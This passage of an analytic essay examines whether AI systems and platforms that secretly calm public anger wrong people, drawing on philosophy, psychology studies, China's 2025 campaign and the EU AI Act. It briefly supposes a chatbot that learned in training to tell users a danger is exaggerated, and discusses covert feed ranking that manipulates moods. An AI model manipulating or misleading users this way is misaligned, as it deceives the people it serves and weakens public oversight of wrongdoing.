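2. Apt anger is worth something in itself, whatever its effects.
3. So people whose apt anger would make things worse have a real reason to feel it and a real reason not to.
4. Victims of injustice often face this conflict through no fault of their own.
5. Forcing people into such a conflict is a further injustice, which Srinivasan calls affective injustice.

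The second premise is the most disputable. To support it, Srinivasan describes a person who has all the right moral beliefs and does everything she ought to do, but feels nothing about injustice. Something seems to be missing in her, as it would be in someone who knew that a piece of music was beautiful but never enjoyed it. By expressing anger, people also call on others to recognise the wrong.

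A sceptic could reply that only actions matter, and that anger is useful only when it leads to good ones. Srinivasan answers that the same reasoning would make beauty and knowledge worthless apart from their effects. This is a good answer to anyone who values those things for their own sake, but it leaves open how much apt anger is worth compared with a night's sleep. Srinivasan argues that critics of anger should explain why prudence must always take priority, though she doesn't claim that apt anger always matters more. She also dislikes the opposite advice, "nurse your anger!", because it can mean treating a suffering person as a tool for a cause.

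The fifth premise is more convincing when somebody is responsible for the conflict. Suppose the town council ignores anyone who sounds angry, which forces residents to choose between staying angry and being heard. A company that calms the residents makes them easier for the council to deal with, but it gives the council no reason to listen to angry people.

The company might say that it changes only how people express their anger, and that they may feel as angry as they like. Srinivasan replies that for many people, a raised voice is part of being angry, so they can't give up the raised voice and keep the anger. This reply is stronger against a ban on shouting than against the forum assistant, since the father can soften a sentence and stay furious, although his neighbours still won't see the accusation.

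### What calming down costs the wronged person

Some of the drawbacks depend on how people calm down. In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills consider what would happen if victims of oppression used each of the strategies Gross described to get rid of justified anger.

A British Pakistani man could avoid colleagues he knows to be racist, but he would take less part in working life and have no chance to change anyone's mind. A woman could stop listening when her colleagues make sexist jokes, but she might not learn which of them she should never be alone with.

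Reappraisal usually does people good, but it can go wrong when their anger is justified. If a woman who has suffered harassment persuades herself that it wasn't harassment, she gives up a true belief. If she tries to see the bigger picture, she may notice how often such things happen to her and become angrier. If she looks at the incident as an outsider would, she may find it harder to tell the man who harassed her, "You wronged me."

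She could also stay angry but hide it. Archer and Mills cite research linking this to worse memory, lower well-being and a higher risk of heart disease. They add that people who hide their anger often direct it at other victims. Audre Lorde, for example, wrote that she tended to direct her suppressed anger at other black women.

Archer and Mills conclude that victims of injustice can calm down only in ways that make the injustice harder to fight or in a way that harms themselves. This dilemma is probably less strict than they suggest. Someone can think "this is terrible, and I'll ring a lawyer on Monday", which lets her rest without hiding anything or changing her mind about what happened. Archer and Mills accept that people may often regulate justified anger for their own sake, for example by counting to ten. They object mainly to other people demanding it.

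Software can calm residents without any effort on their part, but they may still face some of the other drawbacks. The platform's ranking works like avoidance and distraction, so residents know less about the water and have less influence on what happens. The woman who ignores her colleagues at least knows she has stopped listening. The forum assistant is closer to suppression. The chatbot's remark about the clinic is the harmless kind of reappraisal because it doesn't change the woman's opinion of the managers.

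Archer and Mills would prefer that people who react badly to justified anger learn to control their own emotions. They also doubt that people respond better to calm protest. The American football player Colin Kaepernick protested against racism by quietly kneeling during the national anthem, and many people still called for his team to fire him. A company that wants less conflict in the town could therefore start by helping the managers and the council listen to angry people without becoming defensive.

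### Disagreement about affective injustice

*Reframing Affective Injustice* (Hildebrand and Jackson, 2025) lists three alternatives to Srinivasan's definition of "affective injustice". Shiloh Whitney defines it as a refusal to be properly moved by someone's apt anger, Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson as an inappropriate demand that someone regulate their emotions, and Francisco Gallegos as depriving people of emotional goods that they are owed.

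Silent ranking doesn't fit two of these four definitions, because residents with calmer feeds don't face a painful choice between anger and prudence, and nobody has demanded anything of them. But that is only because the platform made the choice for them without telling them, which is little better. Whitney's definition comes closer to fitting, because the platform keeps the father's anger from neighbours who might have been moved by it. Gallegos's definition also applies if residents are owed the chance to react to what really happened.

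Hildebrand and Jackson doubt that the idea of affective injustice adds much. They distinguish feeling angry from acting in anger, and divide angry actions into those that stay within moral limits and those that don't. A furious person can still act prudently, so they think the conflict Srinivasan describes largely disappears. They also cite Katie Stockdale, who points out that everyone sometimes has to choose between an apt emotion and a prudent one. Stockdale thinks the injustice lies mainly in the social conditions around victims, and that "oppression" is a better name for it.

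Hildebrand and Jackson also argue that aptness is too hard to measure. A soldier who learns that his wife has been unfaithful may be angry at once with her, with the war and with a country that seems to have abandoned him. Each anger might be justified separately, but nobody can say how angry he should be overall. They would judge what he does instead of trying to measure whether his anger is apt.

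They are right that the size of an emotion is hard to judge, but its shape is often much easier to judge. We don't need to know exactly how angry the father should be to see that he is angry with the right people. Their view also gives the platform little support. They think people may express anger in any way that respects moral limits, and that others have a duty to listen to claims about justice, even uncomfortable ones. They think it is usually better for people to train themselves out of anger, but this is advice for angry people, and it doesn't authorise a company to do it for them.

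### The case against staying angry

Martha Nussbaum argues that anger is almost never apt, because it involves wanting the wrongdoer to suffer. As Srinivasan summarises the argument, angry people are mistaken if they think that suffering will undo the original harm, and their desire is morally suspect if they want to lower the wrongdoer's status relative to their own. Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, outrage that turns towards preventing the wrong from happening again.

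If this is right, the platform takes away something that residents are better off without. But Srinivasan denies that anger always includes a wish for revenge. When a friend betrays you, you may want her to recognise what she did and to feel the pain of recognising it, without wanting her to be hurt in any other way. Some residents may want the managers to drink the water, while others may want a confession and free blood tests for their children. Nussbaum's argument is strong against the wish for revenge, but a ranking formula that penalises anger treats both groups the same.

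Anger can also be apt and still distort people's thinking. Hildebrand and Jackson cite Glen Pettigrove and Koji Tanaka, who reviewed psychological evidence that angry people blame others too readily, rely more on stereotypes and are slower to change their minds when the evidence changes. A resident of the town who is right about the managers could easily go on to blame the receptionist who answers the utility's phone, and may not believe her when she says she knew nothing.

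Justified anger can also hurt people at home who did nothing to cause it. Hildebrand and Jackson describe wartime letters in which soldiers took out their anger from the front on wives and girlfriends. They also cite the writer bell hooks, who recalled that black Americans learned early that showing rage to the wrong white people could get them killed, so they took it out on one another.

Staying involved can be hard on the person as well. In *The Emotional Cost of Political Engagement*, Walker, Son and colleagues (2026) followed 259 people in two studies. In the first, 113 Americans wrote diary entries and rated their feelings up to 23 times over eight weeks, starting the day after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Political engagement was associated with large mood swings but not with lasting bad moods, and the swings predicted greater anxiety. The research concerned political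 involvement in general, and anxious people may simply have less stable moods. Even so, the findings are a good reason to take a resident seriously if she says she needs a week off from being angry.

### Whether calmer people do less about injustice

Calming people's anger would be easier to defend if they kept opposing the injustice afterwards. An earlier meta-analysis found that negative emotions such as anger usually predict political action better than the mere belief that something is unjust. In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2019) therefore suspected that people who calmed themselves down would take less political action.

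Six studies included 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton. In all six, people who reappraised more, or more successfully, reported or planned less political action, such as protesting, donating or contacting representatives. The correlations were modest, between −0.13 and −0.28. When the researchers contacted one group again in January 2017, the link between earlier reappraisal and the actions people had actually taken was weaker (−0.09) and statistically significant in only one of two types of analysis.

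These correlations don't show that calming people made them less active. People who care less about politics may find it easier both to calm down and to stay at home. Ford and colleagues therefore ran two of the studies as experiments. Before watching a two-minute news film about Donald Trump's first 100 days as president, half the participants learned to reinterpret what they saw, for instance by telling themselves that it would look like a blip in 20 years. The others let themselves react naturally.

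| | Told to reappraise | Reacted naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, first experiment (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 4.33 |
| Anger, second experiment (1 to 7) | 4.10 | 4.52 |
| Planned political action, first experiment (0 to 88) | 16.54 | 14.94 |
| Planned political action, second experiment (0 to 88) | 16.93 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal reduced anger, although the difference in the second experiment fell just short of statistical significance. But it didn't reduce planned action. The people who had calmed themselves planned slightly more action, but those differences could easily be chance.

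Ford and colleagues still think that calming discourages action, because people with weaker negative emotions planned to do less. They suggest that something else cancelled out this effect. Being told how to feel may have annoyed some participants and made them more determined to act. This is possible, but the link between emotion and action was only a correlation, even in the experiments. The results are better evidence that reappraisal makes people feel better than that it discourages them from acting.

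If their explanation is right, it is a reason not to calm people secretly. A hidden change to a feed might discourage action more than open advice would, because people can't resent an instruction they never received. Nobody has tested this.

Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026) found the same correlation in *Political Is Personal*, which surveyed 1,188 people five times around the 2024 American election. Those who regulated their emotions successfully had better well-being but weaker intentions to take political action. The psychological benefits also differed between racial groups, so one calming policy might not help everyone equally.

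### Friendly contact and false hope

Friendliness may also weaken opposition to injustice by making people expect better treatment than they will get. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Saguy and colleagues divided participants into groups with more and less power and had them talk about either what the groups had in common or how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, members of the weaker groups expected fairer treatment from the stronger ones. The stronger groups then treated them less fairly than the weaker groups had expected.

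Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer tended to support social change less. These were correlations, so they can't show that friendly contact changed anyone's politics.

Later research suggests that any effect on politics is small. Reimer and Sengupta (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, combined 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. People who had more contact with advantaged groups tended to perceive slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07), engage in slightly less collective action (−0.06) and show slightly less support for policies to help their group (−0.07). A correlation of −0.07 accounts for about half of one per cent of the differences between people, and the true correlation for collective action could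 be zero.

The results also varied a lot. Reimer and Sengupta estimated that between 25 and 36 per cent of studies would find the opposite relationship, depending on the outcome. When they accounted for people's unpleasant experiences with the advantaged group, positive contact no longer predicted any of the three outcomes. Perhaps bad experiences drive people to act, and friendly contact doesn't discourage them. But only two of the 140 samples came from experiments, so the evidence can't show whether this is true.

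The laboratory result is still a useful warning for designers of de-escalation assistants. Suppose an assistant encourages residents and managers to talk about their children, and the residents then expect a generous settlement. If the utility offers them very little, the pleasant conversation will have left them less prepared. Medical Xpress' *The irony of harmony* (2009) reports the researchers' suggestion that people should discuss both what they share and the inequality between them.

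### Whether software can recognise fitting anger

A company can't reliably avoid these problems by calming only anger that doesn't fit the facts if its software reads only people's posts. Suppose the contamination in a second town was an accident nobody could have detected, but a false rumour blames the managers. A father in each town writes that the managers knowingly poisoned his children. The software must treat both fathers the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

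A language model that can search the news would do better, since it could find the utility's emails. But people often become suspicious before the proof is public. A company that relied on published reports would keep calming residents until a journalist found the emails the managers were hiding. The company might be following Srinivasan's conditions, because people who don't yet know what happened aren't aptly angry about it, but it would still be helping the managers hide what they did.

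Judging whether anger is proportionate would be harder still. Software is quite poor at estimating how agitated people are, and if Hildebrand and Jackson are right, even a perfect measurement wouldn't show how agitated they should be. Human judgements of anger can be prejudiced. Srinivasan notes that sexists dismiss angry women as shrill and racists dismiss angry black people as thugs. A system trained on onlookers' ratings could learn the same prejudices.

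Threats and abuse are easier to identify because they are wrong no matter who is right about the water. Threatening to follow a manager home is wrong in both towns. This fits Hildebrand and Jackson's proposal to judge what people do rather than how angry they should be. Software will still sometimes mistake a joke or a quotation for a threat.

### Three policies for an angry town

The platform could reduce all anger, reduce only abuse, or leave the anger alone and help people act on their complaints. The table shows how each policy might treat four posts.

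| Post | Lower all anger | Lower only abuse | Help people act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father's accusation | Moves it down | Leaves it alone | Offers to help him write to the regulator |
| A furious post listing the affected streets | Moves it down | Leaves it alone | Adds directions for getting water tested |
| Insults aimed at the utility's receptionist | Moves them down | Moves them down | Suggests whom to complain to instead |
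| A threat to follow a manager home | Moves it down, though people can still find it | Removes it and reports it | Has no suitable help to offer |

If the company ranks all angry posts lower, it doesn't have to decide whether the managers are guilty. This can also work in a limited sense, since the re-ranking experiment on X made people less angry while they scrolled. But the residents have much more to be angry about than the managers do, so the rule mostly lowers posts by the people who were wronged.

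Lowering only abuse does more to protect the staff, because it deals with the threat directly. It also leaves the father's accusation visible. Some posts will contain both a threat and useful information. The platform could remove such a post, tell the author why, and invite him to repost the information without the threat.

Helping people act is the most promising policy for those whose anger is justified, provided that the platform also removes threats. It doesn't require software to work out whose anger is justified. It would also be useful to people who are mistaken. In the second town, for example, a request for the utility's records would help show that the rumour was false. Helping people act may also reduce the conflict between feeling better and staying involved. In *Too upset to stay engaged?*, from the University of Toronto, Ford suggests that people might stay politically active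 without relying on negative emotions if they work in a group with a common goal, or cultivate hope or compassion.

This policy also has risks, because a company that helps people campaign gains influence over politics and might help only the causes it likes. It could reduce this danger by offering the same help to everyone, including employees of the utility who want to answer an accusation. The help also has to be real, because a complaint form that nobody reads would calm people by making them think they had done something.

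### When calming wrongs someone who feels better

If a system could lower a resident's anger without changing anything else she knows or does, almost all the harms that Archer and Mills describe would disappear. She would lose only the value that Srinivasan thinks apt anger has in itself.

If she had asked for this, it is hard to see how anyone would have wronged her. People may decide how much of their lives to spend being angry, even when their anger is justified. If the company did it without asking, she would have a complaint, though perhaps a small one, because it made that decision for her.

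Real systems usually change more than the feeling, and her complaint is more serious the more they take away besides her anger. It is much more serious if she is calm because she no longer sees which streets are affected, has come to believe that the managers made an honest mistake, or thinks that nobody else in town minds. In each case she feels better partly because she knows less about a wrong done to her, so her feeling better can't show that the company treated her well.

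The chatbot did none of this to the woman at two in the morning. She asked for help, and she woke up knowing everything she had known the night before. If she was still furious when the clinic opened, the chatbot had no reason to calm her again unless she asked.

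## Control over the mood of a whole public

One person can do most of what critics of these systems object to. A friend can manipulate you, a doctor can overrule you for your own good, and a husband can talk his wife out of anger she is right to feel. If calming millions of people is only the same thing repeated, it is exactly as bad as the individual cases added together. There are four main reasons to think that calming a whole public might be different: tiny effects add up, one mistake reaches everybody, problems are harder to see when people are calm, and power over a public's mood may make people less free even when those who hold it mean well.

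### Small effects on very many people

Suppose anger in a country of 100 million people follows a bell curve, and a new ranking formula lowers everyone's anger by 0.02 standard deviations. The largest effects in the 2012 Facebook experiment were this size, though it measured words rather than anger. Nobody would notice the change in themselves, but it would move many people below any given level of anger.

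| Angrier than the old average by at least | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 135,000 | 126,400 | 8,600 fewer |
| 1 standard deviation | 15,865,500 | 15,386,400 | 479,100 fewer |

If the people in the top row are the ones who might attack somebody, the formula does a great deal of good, so the calculation supports well-meant calming at least as much as it counts against it. But people in the second row may be just angry enough to write to a representative or go to a meeting, and the formula reduces their number by about 56 for each person it moves out of the top row. In the water case, with 40,000 residents, there would be three or four fewer extremely angry people and about 190 fewer moderately angry ones.

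These figures depend on the bell curve and on the formula affecting everyone equally. The angriest people may look for angry posts wherever the platform puts them, and then the top row would hardly change. The 8,600 people who move from just above the line to just below it become only slightly less angry, which matters only if people act differently on either side.

Small effects add up across many people, so a company has good reason to take them seriously. But a large total doesn't make calming a public different in kind from calming individuals, because ten thousand therapists who each had the same slight effect on ten thousand patients would produce the same total.

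### One mistake for everybody

Suppose each of 10,000 therapists has 100 patients and an independent 1 per cent chance of adopting a method that makes all of them worse. On average 10,000 patients will be harmed, and the number will nearly always be between 8,000 and 12,000. A chatbot with a million users and a 1 per cent chance of a bad update also harms 10,000 people on average, but it has a 99 per cent chance of harming nobody and a 1 per cent chance of harming all million users.

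The average harm is the same, so the chatbot is worse only if harm to everyone at once is worse than the same harm spread out. It often will be, because a million people can't all find other help in the same week, and no patients are left unaffected whose progress would reveal the mistake.

Chatbot companies have already upset many users at once. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adults outside Italy lost the feature too, and some felt this as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and flattered users less. Both changes were partly protective, and less flattery is probably an improvement for many people.

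*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20 per cent of those on Replika and 15 per cent of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

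De Freitas cautions that these are words, not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit may not be typical users. Upset people may also post more, so the share of negative posts could rise much faster than the share of unhappy users. But the reaction seems to be more than irritation with a product. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. The users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet more than their companion. Their expected disappointment was not noticeably higher, which suggests they had something closer to grief in mind.

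A defender could reply that a company can also correct a mistake for everyone at once, whereas retraining 100 bad therapists would take years. OpenAI did something like this. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes how OpenAI made GPT-4o available again after thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, though it later scheduled a final shutdown for February 2026.

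This is a good reply for companion chatbots, whose users notice a new personality immediately. It is much weaker for unannounced changes to feed ranking, because people can't protest against a change they haven't noticed. A careful company could still reduce the risk by changing a few feeds at a time and checking for problems before changing more.

### What an angry public tells people

Public anger also helps officials judge which problems are most serious. Suppose a government inspector can investigate only one of two towns. In the first, the water is contaminated, and people write 2,000 angry posts a day about it. In the second, the water merely smells odd, and they write 400. If a platform's ranking system halves the number that circulate widely in each town, the inspector sees 1,000 and 200 and still goes to the right town. But if the platform sets a target for calm, and its system keeps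 increasing the penalty on angry posts until only 300 circulate widely in each town, the inspector can't tell from the posts which town has the worse problem.

The residents lose information too. Someone deciding whether to complain will want to know how many of her neighbours are angry, because one complaint is easier to ignore than a thousand. If a chatbot calms one resident, the others can still find out how the town feels, but they may have no way of knowing if a platform calms everyone.

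The best reply is that public anger was never a very accurate measure of how serious a problem is. False rumours can make people furious, and ranking posts by engagement exaggerates anger, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. A platform that only removed this exaggeration might make anger more informative. Inspectors can also find problems without relying on public anger, for example by testing water.

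Somebody still has to decide where to test, and the utility in the water case would probably not have asked for an inspection. A platform could preserve much of the information by counting the angry posts about each local issue before ranking them, and publishing the counts. The inspector would then see the counts of 2,000 and 400 even if the feeds were calm. Residents would know that their neighbours were angry, but they would still not see what the posts said.

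### A kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has helped revive an old idea that being free means not being under anyone's arbitrary power. In his sense, people who have such power over others dominate them, even if they never use it. *Mind the Economy / Justice 143*, a discussion of Pettit's work in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, explains that power is arbitrary when those who hold it can interfere at will, without having to answer for it, justify it or consider the interests of the people affected.

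Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to the Romans, who regarded slaves as unfree no matter how much their masters let them do. He also cites the American colonists of the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared at the same time that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that Parliament was being "a kindly boss" but was still claiming to be the boss.

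Applied to these systems, the argument runs:

1. A company that can raise or lower a public's anger at will has arbitrary power over that public.
2. Whoever has arbitrary power over people dominates them, even by using it kindly.
3. People who are dominated are less free.
4. So the company makes people less free, even if it only ever calms those who are better off calm.

People's contentment doesn't strengthen the company's case. *Freedom*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises Pettit's argument that freedom isn't the same as getting what you want. If it were, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want whatever the warden wanted. A resident who doesn't mind the platform's power because the platform has calmed her is in a similar position.

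The first premise is questionable because the effects researchers have measured so far are small. But domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a company with slight power over people's moods could still dominate them slightly. A more general objection is that people everywhere have power over others that they don't use. Your neighbours could band together and drive you out of town, and if that possibility were enough to make you unfree, nobody would be free. Pettit's defenders can answer that the law would probably stop the neighbours, whereas nothing stops the platform. Pettit acknowledges that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role republicans give this kind of freedom in deciding what states should do.

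The company's strongest reply is to accept Pettit's definition but deny that its power is arbitrary. A court can take away your house without dominating you if it has to follow the law, give reasons and face an appeal. Similarly, a platform that had to justify its rules to people who could overturn them might influence a public's mood without dominating that public.

This is a good reply for a platform that has to answer to someone, but few do. OpenAI listened to the #Keep4o protesters but was free to ignore them, so on Pettit's view their success was like the repeal of the Stamp Act. Users have other ways to resist. According to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), people who felt that updates had spoiled their relationship with a chatbot wrote instructions to preserve its behaviour or moved to another company's product. Leaving helps less with a feed, because a resident who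 closes her account still lives among neighbours whose feeds the platform calms.

Domination doesn't require many people, since a master can dominate a single slave. But control over a whole public's mood can weaken one check on the powerful, which is that people get angry at abuses of power and then protest, sue or vote. A company that can make a public less angry can also make it less angry at the company. When an employer bullies one worker, her friends can be angry on her behalf, but a whole public has few outsiders to turn to. This seems the best reason to think that calming millions is different in kind from calming one person, though how much it matters depends on how strong the power becomes.

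### China's campaign against negative emotions

On 22 September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions" on social media and in short videos and livestreams. Its stated aim was a more civil and rational internet. *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*, an article from the state-run outlet Newsgd, describes four targets. Separate rules from 2026 deal with human-like AI.

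| Target | Some of the regulator's examples |
|---|---|
| Antagonism between groups | Stigmatising people by region or gender; urging fans to insult and attack others |
| Fear and anxiety | Invented disasters; forged government announcements; fake experts who sell courses to worried people |
| Violence and hostility | Footage of gore, animal abuse or self-harm; AI-generated videos that glamorise violence |
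| Excessive pessimism | Claims that hard work or education is useless; memes that belittle oneself |

Some of this would be easy to defend anywhere, because a forged emergency announcement, for example, can get people hurt. *China's internet censors have a new target*, a CNN report by Liu, quotes a state media commentary arguing that divisive posts can cause panic and conflict offline. The platform in the water case had a similar reason for calming the town.

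The category of pessimism is much harder to defend. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, had reached 18.9 per cent that August, so a graduate who wrote that education was useless might have been describing his own life honestly. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* reports that state television's list of antagonistic comments included advice to stay single and childless for peace of mind.

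### Two influencers

Zhang Xuefeng, who had tens of millions of followers, advised families on which degrees led to jobs. He bluntly told students without money or connections to avoid journalism. Accounts of his punishment differ. Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, writes that the authorities banned all his accounts on the campaign's first day. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) and the BBC's *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet* describe a temporary limit that stopped him from gaining followers.

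Hu Chenfeng made videos about the cost of living. In 2023 he took a 78-year-old woman shopping to show what her monthly pension of 107 yuan (about $15) would buy, and censors removed the video within hours. In 2025 he became known for sorting people into "Apple" and "Android" types, roughly the well-off and everyone else. According to the BBC, his posts disappeared from every major platform in September, in the week before the campaign began.

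The regulator gave no reasons at the time. In December, according to China Daily, it accused Hu of deliberately stirring up conflict between groups and closed all his accounts. In the same notice, reprinted by GMT8 Press, it attributed Zhang's suspension to vulgar language in livestreams. Many people had suspected the reason was his gloomy advice, or his public promise to donate millions if China invaded Taiwan. Zhang's case is therefore uncertain evidence of a crackdown on pessimism, while Hu's fits the campaign's first category quite closely.

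Critics object to the method as well as the aim. David Bandurski of the China Media Project argues that officials use sweeping "special actions" instead of clear and consistent rules, and that platforms unsure of the limits will delete more to be safe. Simon Sihang Luo, a social scientist in Singapore, told the BBC that stopping people from venting might make them feel worse, and that such campaigns rarely remove the social causes of a problem. Ja Ian Chong, a political scientist also in Singapore, expected the tone online to change more than the underlying mood, but nobody seems to have measured whether he or Luo was right.

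### The part that algorithms played

When a state closes a man's accounts, it is censoring him, which differs from automated ranking. A state can punish people who disobey, and it can silence someone on every platform at once. When a company moves a post down, the post stays online, and the author can usually publish it elsewhere.

The Chinese campaign partly combined the two. The regulator inspected rankings and recommendations as well as comments, and punished platforms for what appeared in their trending lists. Caixin's *China's Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) counted five such platforms that September. Wang writes that platforms deleted posts or limited how many people saw them. Global Voices reports that platforms also promoted stories of people cheerfully persevering in low-paid jobs.

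Chinese platforms have software that could do this. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that they scan posts with AI systems, including ones that estimate the emotion in a text, and block some posts automatically, while human reviewers decide ambiguous cases. Huanqiu's *抖音发布2024治理报告* reports that in January 2025 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, announced that views of improper speech had fallen by 63 per cent and that it was encouraging positive content. But that was eight months before the campaign, and views can fall either because a platform deletes posts or because it ranks them lower. The campaign should not be treated as a test of automated calming, because none of these accounts explains how a ranking formula changed while it was running.

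### How the objections apply to the campaign

The worry about tiny effects doesn't apply well to the bans, because the authorities targeted a few people with enormous audiences. It would apply better if platforms ranked millions of gloomy posts slightly lower, but nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the total effect.

A single vague policy led to errors on many platforms at once, at least if the aim was to reduce gloom. Global Voices describes a blogger called Xiao A, who slept in cheap hostels and internet cafes, ate one takeaway meal a day and often looked cheerful. Shortly before the campaign, platforms removed him and others who had given up on regular careers, citing only "content violations". They may have removed him for his way of life rather than his mood. In that case the removal wasn't an error, but the aim was less benevolent than it sounded.

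The campaign also illustrates how people lose information. Zhang's accounts returned to normal in October. Wang reports that in his first livestream afterwards, Zhang said every degree had great potential and graduates in any field could find satisfying work. A family choosing a degree would have learned more from his earlier advice, even though he made mistakes, such as once recommending civil engineering to everyone. When he died of a cardiac arrest in March 2026, the *New York Times* columnist Li Yuan interpreted the public grief as a quiet rebuke to China's education system, according to *Zhang Xuefeng (1984-2026), guided Chinese families through the college admissions process* (2026). If she was right, people could see in the mourning a criticism that they could no longer easily voice.

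The Chinese government itself may not have lost much information. It publishes unemployment figures, and the BBC reports that experts think the Communist Party is well aware of the pessimism. But Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that censorship gradually blinds the censors too. People who fear punishment write less about politics or invent code words, so censorship software has fewer examples to learn from.

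Pettit's objection fits this case best. The regulator could restrict Zhang and later restore him without giving a reason for either decision. His return was welcome, but it was still the decision of a kindly master. One Chinese commenter, whose post China Digital Times translated, disliked Zhang but still objected that a ban needs a stated reason, even a flimsy one. The regulator kept its power after the two months ended. Xu (2025) reports in *Influencers barred from vulgar, false, or harmful content* that in late December the regulator issued a list of prohibited behaviour to make its management of influencers routine.

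A private platform that calms a town has far less power than the Chinese regulator, since it can't fine anyone or close their accounts on other sites. Residents could reasonably fear the regulator more and still ask the same things of both, such as clear rules and a way to challenge them.

### Four safeguards

The safeguards that people most often propose for such systems answer different objections.

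| Safeguard | What it does well | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published objectives | Lets people object to a rule, and lets officials allow for its effects | The company can still ignore the objections |
| User controls | Protect people from a policy that doesn't suit them | Don't protect them from its effects on their neighbours |
| Outside audit | Can detect effects that no individual would notice | Changes nothing unless the company has to act on the findings |
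| Appeal | Makes the company answer for its decisions | Useless to people who don't know about the decision |

A published objective has to be precise. The Chinese regulator announced what it wanted, but platforms still had to guess what counted as excessive pessimism. Stray and colleagues did better by publishing their ranker's exact weights, which let anyone check how it would treat a post.

User controls also help auditors, who can compare people who turn down the calmer feed with everyone else. The comparison is imperfect, since people who turn it down may have been angrier to begin with. Groups chosen at random from volunteers would allow a better comparison.

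They would also need many participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations at the usual significance level, a simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups. Stray's team had to search hard to find far fewer, so outside researchers using browser extensions are unlikely to recruit enough. They would need access to the platform's own data, and a power to demand that access would help the public more than a promise of openness.

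Of the safeguards, appeal addresses domination most directly, provided that whoever hears the appeal can overrule the company. The father can't appeal unless the company tells him it moved his post down. His neighbours are worse off, because they would have to complain about posts they never saw. It would therefore help if a residents' association or the town council could challenge the ranking rule itself, and if emergency rules expired after a few days unless the company justified them again.

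The people who hear these appeals should see the posts, including those about the company, in the order they would have had without the penalty. They should not rely on the calmed feed to decide whether the calming was justified.

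## What the law forbids and what it requires

A company could secretly use AI to calm the people of a town without breaking any law specific to AI. The European Union bans manipulation by AI systems, but only when it is likely to cause significant harm. China has a similar ban and also requires some chatbots to calm users who become extremely upset. Chatbot laws in Illinois, New York and California mostly concern suicide, telling users that they are talking to a machine, and who may offer therapy.

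### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists banned uses of AI, starting with manipulation. A company breaks this rule by selling or using an AI system if all of these are true:

1. the system uses subliminal techniques, which people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
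3. they therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
4. this causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025. That same month, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation in *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

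In the water case, silent ranking may well meet the first condition. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. The company could reply that every feed does this, but most feeds don't do it to keep people in a town from noticing their neighbours' anger.

The forum assistant is less likely to meet the condition, because the father can see the suggestion. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, though the father can still press "no" even when he is tired. The chatbot doesn't meet the condition, because it told the woman the truth and openly did what she asked. It might if it had learned in training to tell everyone that the danger was exaggerated. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine without intentions can manipulate anyone, but under the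 guidelines a system can break the ban even if no human intended it to manipulate people.

The second and third conditions concern decisions, not feelings. If a resident is less angry but acts as she would have anyway, the system hasn't distorted her behaviour. The 400 people who stayed home from the council meeting did decide differently. But the European Commission requires a substantial effect, and it expects authorities to start with the average member of the affected group, whose plans didn't change. An authority could answer that an informed decision requires relevant information, including what the AI system may be doing to people, and the residents had none.

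Harm is the hardest condition to meet. The main kinds that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Missing a council meeting is none of these, although wider harm to society can make other harms more serious. Suppose the platform ranks the list of affected streets lower, and some children drink the water for another day and fall ill. Whether this harm is significant depends on how many children fall ill, how badly and for how long, and the guidelines treat children as especially vulnerable. The company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, since angry posts about contaminated water are an obvious place to find warnings. The same ranking rule could therefore be illegal if children fall ill but outside the ban if residents only miss a meeting, even though the company treated the residents the same way in both cases.

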